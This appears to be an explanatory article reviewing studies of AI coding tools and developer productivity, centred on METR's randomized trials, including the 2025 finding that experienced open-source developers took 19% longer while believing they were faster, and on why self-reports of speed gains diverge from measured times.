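The best evidence for replacing human reading comes from a company that He and colleagues studied, where AI came to review most pull requests and no sudden damage appeared. But people still reviewed 68% of the changes, so this tested reducing human review rather than replacing it, and the study did not measure how many faults the AI reviewers caught.

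Finding faults, even all of them, is only part of code review. Colleagues who read each other's changes also learn how the program works, and they need that knowledge when the program fails in a way the tests didn't cover.

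## Did AI make experienced developers faster in the 2025 randomized trial?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had saved them time. METR's trial, which ran from February to June 2025, compared complete tasks with and without AI. An assistant that writes code in seconds can still make the whole job slower, because reading, testing and correcting the code takes time.

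### How the trial worked

The 16 developers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. They included GHC, a compiler for the language Haskell, and scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

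Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. METR asked them to break up anything that would take more than two hours. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. METR assigned 25 early tasks by a different random method, but leaving those out hardly changes the result (+20%).

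Defining the tasks before randomizing them avoids a weakness of earlier field experiments, which counted lines of code, commits or pull requests. AI can increase all of these without saving any work, because it may write wordier code or lead developers to split a change into smaller pieces. Other experiments timed artificial tasks. Peng and colleagues, for example, reported a 56% speed-up when developers wrote a basic web server, but the models' training data probably included many such programs.

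On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tools they wanted, or none. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a paid version of the Cursor code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR held a half-hour call with each developer to make sure they could give Cursor's agent an instruction, accept its changes and undo them. On the other tasks, developers couldn't use generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, but could still use search engines. The trial therefore measures the effect of having AI available, which isn't quite the effect of using it. In the usable recordings that METR labelled, developers gave no instructions to a model in 16.4% of the tasks that allowed AI.

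The developers reported their active time up to the pull request, plus any time they spent on changes after a colleague's review. The total includes the time they spent checking the code but not the colleague's time. METR also asked them to record their screens. For the tasks with suitable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on the developers' reports, so errors in the reported times are unlikely to explain the result.

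### From 246 tasks to one percentage

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues wanted to estimate this quantity:

change in completion time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The estimate was +19%, meaning that tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%. If METR repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. The whole interval is above zero, which indicates a slowdown, but its lower end is so close to zero that AI may have made very little difference.

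The blog Second Thoughts calls the result a 19% decrease in productivity, which slightly overstates it. Someone who takes 19% longer to do the same work gets 84% as much done per hour (1 ÷ 1.19), a decrease of 16%.

Dividing the raw averages gives +34% rather than +19% because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be somewhat longer. Before the coin flips, developers had forecast that these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A difference of that size can easily arise by chance. The first forecast is about 9% higher, so a rough correction is to divide 1.34 by 1.09. This gives about 1.23, or +23%, which removes most of the gap.

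Becker and colleagues made the correction with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how a quantity depends on several others at once:

log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + ε

Here AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 otherwise, α is a constant, δ describes how actual times increase with forecast times, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. The coefficient β compares tasks with and without AI allowed that developers expected to take equally long. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.174 means that tasks took about 19% longer when AI was allowed. The forecasts are a fair measure of difficulty because developers made them before they knew which tasks would allow AI.

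Using logarithms also limits the influence of very long tasks. A task that takes eight hours instead of four counts no more than one that takes 40 minutes instead of 20. This probably accounts for the rest of the difference between the raw figure and the estimate. Becker and colleagues also tried other versions of the regression, which gave similar slowdowns.

### What developers and experts expected

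The developers' forecasts implied that AI would reduce completion time by 24%. Their answers to a survey after the study implied that it had reduced the time by 20%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. The economists predicted a reduction of 39% and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

For a task that takes 60 minutes without AI, these percentages translate as follows:

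| Source of the figure | Change in completion time | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | 61 to 83 minutes |

On average, developers believed they had saved 12 minutes when they had lost about 11. METR (2025) considered making this misjudgement the headline finding because the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. Even at the favourable end of the interval, the task takes 61 minutes, 13 more than the developers believed. METR emphasised the slowdown anyway because it was confident in the measurement and didn't want to play down a result in tension with its earlier research on what AI agents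 could do.

The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI allowed and 0.59 for the others. They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI. It didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and it slowed them down most where they expected it to save the least. They mainly misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, and they still did so after weeks of experience.

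### How much the developers checked

The trial's acceptance rate of under 44% covers only code generated by Cursor and excludes three developers who used their own subscriptions. The rate may be a share of lines, which is what METR collected from Cursor, so it isn't directly comparable with acceptance rates for autocomplete. After rejecting code, developers either tried a new instruction or gave up. One developer reported that he "wasted at least an hour" before undoing all the changes and solving the problem himself.

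In the final survey, 12 of the 16 developers (75%) said they typically read every line of the AI-generated code they used. The other options were skimming it or only checking its output. All 16 said they had to modify AI-generated code, and nine (56%) said they often made major changes. They sound more careful than the respondents to Sonar's survey, but the questions differed, and METR's participants knew that someone might watch their recordings.

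People hired by METR labelled 143 hours of video of the developers working, in steps of about ten seconds, and Becker and colleagues kept the 74 recordings that met their quality checks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, in addition to the time spent writing instructions. They were also idle somewhat more.

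Nine percent is well below the 22% that Mozannar and colleagues found among Copilot users, and it seems low for people who read every line. But it covers only part of the verification, because METR's labels put running tests and trying out the program in a separate category. The labellers also started with the shorter recordings, and many developers didn't record small changes they made after a review.

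In a 71-minute task, reviewing AI output (9%) would take about six minutes and waiting for the AI (4%) about three. By this rough estimate, the two don't fully explain a loss of 11 minutes, especially since developers spent less time writing code. Writing instructions for the AI and idle time probably account for some of the rest.

### Why the tasks may have taken longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't decide about the other ten. They call this analysis speculative, because the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between groups of developers or tasks. The estimated slowdown varied a lot between groups of developers. It was 42% among those who completed every task they were assigned to do without AI, but 21% among those who completed all their assigned tasks, with and without AI.

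Over-optimism about AI is one of the five likely factors in the slowdown. Developers didn't have to use AI, so those who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped, which should have kept the slowdown close to zero. They kept using it, presumably because they thought it helped. This explains why the slowdown continued, but not what took the extra time.

The developers' knowledge of their projects may explain more of the slowdown. Before the coin flips, they rated how familiar they were with each type of task and how much they would need to look up. These ratings cover only the later half of the tasks, but they show a greater slowdown where developers had more experience and could work from memory. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares changes) for the first time, thought AI had saved him three hours. Another said an agent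 had no chance of doing better than him in a specialised part of the program that he maintained. Goedecke, a software engineer, finds this the most convincing explanation in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*. He often uses AI, but mostly for work slightly outside his usual competence, and says he fixes bugs in familiar code much faster than Claude does.

The size of the projects also seems to have made AI less useful. Developers described having to find and undo edits that agents had made to unrelated parts of the code. But the trial didn't include small projects for comparison, so the evidence for this comes mainly from the developers' comments.

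A related problem was that the AI lacked information nobody had written down. For example, a maintainer may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because older data depends on it. Developers may find it hard to put all such information into an instruction. One developer compared AI to a new contributor to the project.

The remaining factor is that the AI output was often unusable. This interacts with the developers' expertise, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a developer tries AI once and writes the code by hand if the attempt fails. If an attempt costs c minutes, including checking, and succeeds with probability p, and the work takes h minutes by hand, then:

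expected time with AI = c + (1 − p) × h

AI saves time only if the time an attempt takes (c) is less than the chance that it succeeds (p) times the time the job takes by hand (h). If two attempts in five succeed, a job that takes ten minutes by hand is worth giving to AI only if the attempt takes less than four minutes. For an expert who could write the same code in five minutes, the limit is two minutes. The same tool, with the same error rate, can therefore help a newcomer and slow down an expert. A developer who makes several failed attempts before giving up loses more time.

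### Explanations that remained open or failed

AI may have led developers to do more work on each task. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but this difference may be due to chance, and the extra code may just reflect wordier code. Developers who thought AI had expanded their tasks were slowed less than the others, which suggests that extra work was not the main cause of the slowdown.

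Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said AI reduced the effort, while others noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that they did so only because they mistakenly believed it made them faster. That doubt is probably right, since a tool that makes tedious work less tiring can be worth a few extra minutes.

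AI may also have made the code worse. On average, developers spent 15 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and nine minutes when it wasn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, and Becker and colleagues didn't see lower quality in the pull requests. But if the difference is real, the developers' colleagues probably also had more work, and the trial didn't count their time.

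An unfamiliar editor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, since developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer when AI was allowed. Old models don't explain it either, because most were among the best available at the time. Developers also rarely used AI when it wasn't allowed. The labellers found it in three of 54 recordings of such tasks, and METR had already excluded one developer who had repeatedly broken the rule.

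Some pull requests had not gone through review by the end of the study, so Becker and colleagues had to assume how much time the developers would have spent on later changes. To test how much this assumption mattered, they added an hour to such tasks in one group and nothing in the other. The slowdown from AI was 14% when they added the hour to tasks done without AI, and 23% when they added it to tasks done with AI.

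### Objections to the trial

Each of the 16 developers worked both with and without access to AI, so differences in ability largely cancel out, and the estimate rests on 246 tasks. The number of developers, which many readers thought too small, therefore matters less than it would if eight had been given AI and the other eight had not. But 16 people are still a weak basis for conclusions about developers in general. When Becker and colleagues allowed for this by resampling developers as well as tasks, the confidence interval became somewhat wider. Since the original interval only just excludes zero, the widening makes it less certain that such developers would generally be slower with AI.

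The estimates for individual developers are much less certain. According to these estimates, 12 of the 16 were slower with AI. Ruben Bloom, who works on the code of the discussion site LessWrong, described his experience in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. His interval ran from taking 40% less time with AI to taking three times as long. Another participant, Quentin Anthony, had the best result, a 38% speed-up, according to *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, a commentary on LessWrong.

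Recht (2025) objects in *Are developers finally out of a job* that developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips, so tiredness or practice may have affected the two groups of tasks differently. If developers did the tasks without AI first, while they were fresh, AI would look worse than it was. No developer reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues agree they can't rule it out.

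Recht also objects that the regression assumes the same effect for everyone. But because a coin flip decided which tasks allowed AI, β still estimates the average difference in log time if some developers gain and others lose. Converting β to a percentage is less reliable, since it requires that AI did not change how widely the times varied around the prediction. Recht would have preferred to see only the mean and spread of the times in each group, but the simple means give the figure of +34%, which is less favourable to AI. He also asked METR to release the data, which it has since done, and he accepts that people are far too optimistic about how much time AI saves.

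A more important objection is that many of the developers lacked practice with the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before. The programmer Simon Willison argues in a blog post about the trial that AI tools take longer to master than most people expect, and that the developers were still learning to use them. *On METR's AI Coding RCT* calls inexperience by far the strongest counterargument.

Nate Rush, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied to Willison that earlier experiments had found speed-ups among people with no more experience of their tools than these developers had. METR had also told the expert forecasters that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor, an underestimate, and they still predicted large time savings. A commenter on *On METR's AI Coding RCT* who had advised METR on the statistics adds that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves as average or better Cursor users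 by the end.

If developers had still been learning the basics, they should have improved during the trial. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. Willison points to the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, who was faster with AI. But a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. Including him changes the estimated speed-up for developers with more than 50 hours from about 25% to roughly zero.

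Two people can't show what hundreds of hours of practice would do, and Rush accepts that such practice might help. He also points out that very experienced AI users may have become worse at programming without AI, which would make AI look more useful in any trial of such users.

The developers also knew when they were using AI, and several said that the study had led them to use it too much. Those who said they were experimenting, or using AI as much as possible, slowed down more than those who used it normally, but Becker and colleagues don't think the difference is clear enough to support a conclusion. Knowing when they were using AI should otherwise have biased the results in its favour, because the developers expected it to save time and reported their own times.

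Some critics suspect that hourly pay encouraged people to work slowly. Bloom replies that the money went to his organisation, and that he had too much other work to waste time for it. METR had avoided bonuses for finished tasks because developers might have split up their work or lowered their standards to earn them. Developers were paid hourly for tasks both with and without AI, so the pay could distort the comparison only if it affected them more when AI was available. This is possible, because an agent that works by itself gives the developer more time to do something else, and the recordings show more idle time with AI.

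### Which work the result describes

Most of the projects whose names METR published are libraries or compilers. Goedecke argues that such software has to meet a higher standard than, for example, a start-up's prototype dashboard, so AI's first attempt is less likely to be good enough. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change in several of these projects without human help. But the agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Their work might have been good enough for a prototype, but the trial's participants would still have had to bring it up to their project's standard.

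The tasks may also have been less suitable for AI than the developers' other work. Bloom held back some important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, where he thought AI might have helped more. These omissions don't bias the comparison between the tasks he did submit, but they mean AI may have been more useful in his work as a whole than in the trial. Becker and colleagues likewise say their result is compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

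The result is also specific to the tools of early 2025. Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus, and they worked mainly with a single assistant in an editor. When METR published the trial in July, Bloom could believe that AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but he found it much harder to believe that the newer models did. METR began another experiment in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing.

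## Why did developers believe they were faster?

Developers in METR's trial believed AI had made them faster, even though the working times they logged were longer for tasks where they could use it. After the last task, Becker and colleagues asked each developer how much AI had changed the time their tasks took. An answer of 2 meant twice as fast, 0.5 meant twice as slow, and 1 meant no change. On average, the answers implied that AI had saved 20% of the time.

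Developers had to sum up weeks of work in one number, and some were probably relying on old memories. METR held each developer's exit interview between one day and about six weeks after their last task. The interview outline included a check of the developer's task data but not a comparison of average times with and without AI.

The developers misjudged what AI contributed, but they weren't poor judges of time in general. Their forecasts correlated about equally well with the actual times whether or not AI was allowed, so they could tell long tasks from short ones about equally well in both conditions. A correlation shows whether tasks with longer forecasts took longer, but not whether the forecasts were consistently too low or too high. For example, a developer who forecasts 30, 60 and 90 minutes for tasks that take 45, 90 and 135 has a perfect correlation of 1, even though every task took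 50% longer than forecast.

### Nobody does the same task twice

Developers did each task only once, so to judge how much time AI had saved, they had to imagine doing the task without it. Most of them would have learned little from comparing their average times with and without AI, because the average developer completed only eight or nine tasks with AI allowed and about seven without, and the tasks varied widely in length. The forecast times for tasks without AI averaged 106 minutes, with a standard deviation of 63 minutes.

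With so few tasks, chance would typically shift the difference between a developer's two averages by more than half an hour, while a 19% slowdown on a 106-minute task is about 20 minutes. This rough calculation assumes that one developer's tasks varied as much as everyone's together, so it overstates the effect of chance for developers whose tasks were similar. But most developers probably still couldn't have found the slowdown in their own logs. METR could detect it because it combined 246 tasks and adjusted for their expected length.

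The missing comparison explains why developers didn't notice the slowdown, but not why they thought they were faster. If they were just guessing, some should have overestimated their speed and others underestimated it.

### Less effort mistaken for less time

Work that takes less effort may also seem to take less time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, using 24 short tasks such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. They asked 401 people to predict how long the tasks would take with and without AI. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with a chat assistant, while a hidden timer ran.

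On average, people accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without AI. With AI, the tasks took almost a minute longer than people predicted, and overall they took about as long as they did without AI. But people who used AI rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time.

The same group's larger set of experiments suggests this can't be the whole explanation. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. They also overestimated how much effort the tasks would take without AI, yet they predicted a time of 99 seconds, close to the actual 93.7. If people simply inferred time from effort, they should have clearly overestimated that time too. Low effort may still make AI-assisted work seem quick, but people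 don't appear to judge the length of all work this way.

These results come from members of the public doing tasks of under five minutes, and the researchers compared people's predictions with other people's times. The results are therefore more relevant to the developers' forecasts than to their estimates afterwards. In another experiment, the researchers tested whether experience corrects the error. People did two tasks, either with AI or alone, and then chose whether to use AI for two easy ones. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Those who had used AI were also less likely to think that the easy tasks would be faster without it. In a separate experiment, AI had made easy tasks about ten seconds slower on average. A short session with AI therefore seems to have strengthened the misjudgement, although weeks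 of use might have a different effect.

In METR's trial, developers disagreed about whether AI made the work easier. One said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems when he used it. METR asked developers to rate the effort of every task from 1 to 5, but Becker and colleagues use interviews and the number of people who kept using Cursor, not the effort ratings, to discuss whether developers traded speed for ease. Comparing each developer's ratings with their estimate of the speed-up would more directly test whether those who found the work easier also thought they were faster.

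### Waiting, near misses and expectations

Developers may also not count the time they spend waiting for the AI, which one said he spent on Twitter, but this would explain only a small part of their error. They believed a 71-minute task had taken 48 minutes, and waiting took up only about three of the 71 minutes. Extra idle time may explain some more of the gap. In the first of Yu and colleagues' papers, people underestimated their time with AI by almost a minute, even though the chat assistant took only about three seconds to answer. METR's developers also included most of the waiting in their logs, since the reported times and the recordings gave nearly the same slowdown. If they left it out, they did so later, when they looked back on the whole study.

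Memorable successes could also mislead developers. Suppose AI saves a developer 20 minutes on each of three tasks but adds 45 minutes to each of two others. If the developer judges AI by how often it helped, they would report a gain despite losing half an hour overall.

Quentin Anthony, one of the few participants who were faster with AI, thinks language models often seem so close to a solution that developers spend too long with them, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). He recommends setting a firm limit on that time. However, developers also remembered failures, as the complaint about a wasted hour shows. METR didn't test whether they remembered successes better than failures, so this explanation is plausible but has little direct support.

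There is better evidence that developers relied on what they already believed. They expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards reported that it had saved 20%, so weeks of work hardly changed their estimate. The economists and machine-learning experts, who did none of the tasks, had expected an even larger saving.

Expectations could also explain why people sometimes underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which participants estimated their gain at about 35% on average, less than the measured speed-up. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes a Copilot experiment, possibly the same one, in which users also underestimated their gains. If people mostly report what they expect from AI, their estimates will be too high when it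 slows them down and too low when it speeds them up a lot. That fits both METR's trial and the earlier result, but two experiments can't establish a general rule.

METR's trial can't separate these explanations, because each could make developers overestimate how much AI helped, and several could affect the same person. The lack of a comparison almost certainly contributed, and prior belief is the most likely reason the errors favoured AI. Waiting was probably a minor factor. Asking developers for an estimate right after each task would have helped show whether they misjudged the time while working or misremembered it later.

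### An earlier case of preference without a time saving

Programmers also liked an early version of Copilot that didn't measurably save them time. *Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) gave 24 people, nearly all students, two short Python tasks each. They did one with Copilot and the other with Intellisense, a conventional tool that suggests one word or symbol at a time. They had 20 minutes per task and could search the internet for both.

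Afterwards, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot and 23 found it more helpful. Those who finished their task took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with Intellisense, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Five participants didn't finish with Copilot and two didn't with Intellisense, a difference that may also be due to chance. If each unfinished task counts as 20 minutes, the individual times average about 11.5 minutes with Copilot and 11.7 with Intellisense.

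Three of the five failures with Copilot began with incorrect code that participants then spent a long time debugging. Half of the participants said its code was hard to understand and change. They liked Copilot mainly because it gave them a starting point and saved them from searching online.

The study by Vaithilingam and colleagues is weaker evidence of misjudgement than METR's trial because they asked which tool people preferred, and people can prefer a tool for reasons other than speed. Only seven participants specifically said that Copilot could save time. Some of them were talking about future work, and may have been right.

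### Speed and value

Surveys often ask about "productivity", which can mean more than time. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found that positive results were most common in studies that relied on perceptions. Studies with objective measures had substantially more neutral and negative results. The review also warns that perceived gains and observed performance may be different things.

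METR tried to separate two meanings of productivity, speed and value, in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked them how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and asked three questions about how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer to the speed question was that tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

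The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website. Suppose the site takes four hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken 30 times as long by hand, while AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours of work. Then:

speed gain = time the week's work would have taken without AI ÷ time it took = (36 + 120) ÷ 40 = 3.9

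Without AI, however, the academic would have spent those four hours on other work, rather than 120 hours on the site. If the website is worth as much as that other work, the value of the week hasn't changed, despite a speed gain of nearly four times. If the website is worth far more, the value of the week rises. A person can therefore truthfully report a large gain in speed while an employer sees hardly any benefit.

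METR considers value the more relevant measure but also the harder one to judge. It asked participants how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI and, in a separate question, about the fraction of the value. METR designed the two questions to produce roughly equivalent answers, but the results differed meaningfully. Selection effects may also have raised the figures, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusual views on AI.

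METR's staff reported lower value gains than any other group in the survey. METR offers four possible reasons. Knowing about the trial may have made the staff's estimates more accurate, or it may have made the staff too sceptical. Their tasks may differ from other people's, or they may be less able to switch to work where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the first reason. If either of the first two is correct, what people have read about AI affects how much they say it helps them, which would support the idea that prior beliefs influenced developers' estimates in the trial.

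Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* reports a self-estimated productivity gain of 50%, up from 20% earlier. Staff used Claude in 60% of their work, up from 28% a year before, and said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with it. Multiplying these shares suggests that about a sixth of all their work was extra. Some of it was probably small repairs, which made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks and which staff said they would normally put off.

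A gain of 50% equals 1.5 times, which is within the range of METR's medians for value but only half its median for speed. The two surveys are hard to compare because METR asked its questions later, when the tools were newer, and worded them differently. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about how long their present tasks would take by hand. They would then count the extra work as the full number of hours it would take a person, as with the website. Because Anthropic sells Claude, its employees may also be unusually skilled with it or unusually inclined to think well of it.

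### Could developers be right about something other than time?

Developers' self-reports may be right about ease, scope or value even when they are wrong about time. *Evolving with AI* (2026) provides some support for this. In its survey, 82.3% of respondents said AI tools had increased their productivity, but only 56.5% said they spent less time coding, so at least a quarter reported higher productivity without reporting less time coding. In the accompanying logs, the number of characters typed by AI users grew by 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. This suggests that AI users did more, though more typing isn't necessarily more useful work.

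The reply doesn't justify the estimates in METR's trial, because developers were asked about time. They had also chosen their tasks before they knew which ones would allow AI, so they had little opportunity to gain value by switching to other work. Some may have done more on each task, but extra work doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the slowdown. The ease of working with AI is a better reason for their decision to keep using it, but a manager who sets deadlines still needs to know that the tasks take longer.

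A large reported gain in value also doesn't prove that the work was more valuable. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This shows that many people think highly of the tools, but the amount they would give up depends on how much they believe the tools help, and that belief is what needs checking. METR also considers this result weak evidence, partly because it used an AI model to estimate the salaries.

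METR examined the seven most extreme responses, in which people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. In two cases, it could see public results of the work and was confident that both people had overstated their gains. Two other people's descriptions of what agents could do seemed doubtful. Another person appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

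These seven people gave unusually high answers, so we can't tell from the check how wrong the typical respondent was. METR still considers average gains as large as those reported plausible, though it suspects that people would give lower figures if they thought about the question longer. It recommends that AI companies also ask managers and productivity researchers, who might judge more impartially. Managers can see what a whole team delivers, but not what it would have delivered without AI.

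## Are developers faster with newer tools?

Developers are probably faster with the coding agents of late 2025 and 2026 than with the tools in METR's first trial, but it is hard to say by how much. METR's second experiment produced an unreliable estimate, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Studies of developers' output avoid this problem, but they count code and pull requests rather than measure how long the work takes.

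### What the earlier experiments measured

Before 2025, the best-known experiments found that AI saved time. Peng and colleagues reported a 56% speed-up for writing a basic web server, and Paradis and colleagues found a 21% saving, both on tasks the researchers had chosen. Giving everyone the same task makes times easy to compare, but developers who write a small web server from scratch don't have to fit it into a million lines of existing code, as METR's participants did.

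Cui and colleagues ran field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work. Those with access to AI completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). If both groups worked the same hours on tasks of the same size, those with AI spent about 21% less time per task (1 ÷ 1.26 = 0.79). METR timed individual tasks instead of counting completed ones.

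The two results conflict less than they seem to. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior developers made most of the gains in Cui's experiments, while senior developers who knew their code base gained little or nothing. METR's participants also knew their projects well. Peng and Cui tested autocomplete or chat assistants, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out, so their results provide little evidence about agents.

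### METR's second experiment

During 2025, open-source developers increasingly used agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR began its second experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. It again randomized tasks that the developers had chosen themselves. The data cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

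METR (2026) reports separate estimates for the two groups:

| Group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval | Time for a 60-minute task with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes (37 to 65) |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes (51 to 65) |

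A negative number means the work took less time, though readers can easily mistake METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" for a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both of the new intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with a small slowdown as well as a large time saving.

The change from +19% to −18% is probably not just chance. The intervals imply that, if the two estimates are independent and AI's true effect stayed the same, a gap this large would arise only about once in 40 times. But other things changed besides the tools. The second figure doesn't include six of the original developers, and the other ten earned a third of their former pay and worked on different tasks.

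The new developers gained less than the returning ones, which is also surprising because Becker and colleagues had expected AI to be more useful in small, new projects. This difference may be due to chance, since the two intervals overlap so much.

### Why METR doesn't trust the estimates

METR's main concern is selection effects, which arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, though METR thinks only a minority of tasks are missing. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

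Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, four of them take 20 minutes each and the other six take 63 minutes each. Using AI for everything would cut the total from 600 minutes to 458, a saving of 24%. If the developer keeps the four quick tasks out of the experiment, METR can randomize only the other six, and it will find that AI makes tasks take 5% longer. If the developer keeps out only two of the four, METR will find a saving of 13%. Both results are accurate for the tasks in the experiment, but they understate how much time AI would save across all ten.

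The example assumes that developers know which tasks AI will speed up. They can be wrong, but those in METR's first trial had some idea, so the tasks developers held back were probably ones where AI would have saved more time than usual. Losing the developers who benefit most from AI would distort the result in the same way.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made giving up AI for half of the tasks less attractive. METR believes that the selection was mainly due to developers' rising expectations of AI, and that the lower pay contributed.

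Other problems arose after the randomization. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that turned out to be long, the ones they finished would make work without AI look faster than it was. Some also said that using AI changed the quality of their finished work or how many tests they wrote, so their times with and without AI are for slightly different work.

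Agents also make hours hard to count. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task, works on something else for 30 minutes while it runs, and then spends ten minutes checking the output. The developer could log 40 minutes, which includes half an hour also spent on other work, or ten, which leaves out any time lost switching between the two jobs. When several agents run at once, this choice could affect a study's result more than AI does.

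METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers. That is reasonable given the missing people and tasks, but differences in quality or timekeeping could bias the estimates in either direction. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The conversations are also weak evidence, because developers in the first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

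### Do some tasks and developers benefit more?

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's published data to see whether AI's effect varied. TFD estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before the randomization, that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the other tasks.

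This is limited support for METR's view that developers held back tasks where AI would have helped more than average. TFD tried several cut-offs, chose one that gave a large difference, and didn't calculate how much of that difference might be due to chance. The cut-off is also an hour saved, rather than a percentage of the task's time, so it mostly picks out long tasks.

TFD also estimated the effect for each developer, and the largest saving was 25%. The 57 developers completed about 800 tasks, an average of only about 14 each, so the estimate for any one person is very uncertain.

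Finally, TFD makes a rough guess that the experiment would have found a time saving of 20% without the selection effects. This assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing, that AI saves more time on the missing tasks, and that the missing developers resemble the one who gained the most. The assumptions are meant to favour a large speed-up, and TFD doesn't present the figure as a correction. The saving could still be higher than 20%, because AI may help far more with some of the missing tasks than with any in the data. For example, if AI cuts a task from 20 hours to two, it saves 90% of the time.

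### More code, but far fewer extra releases

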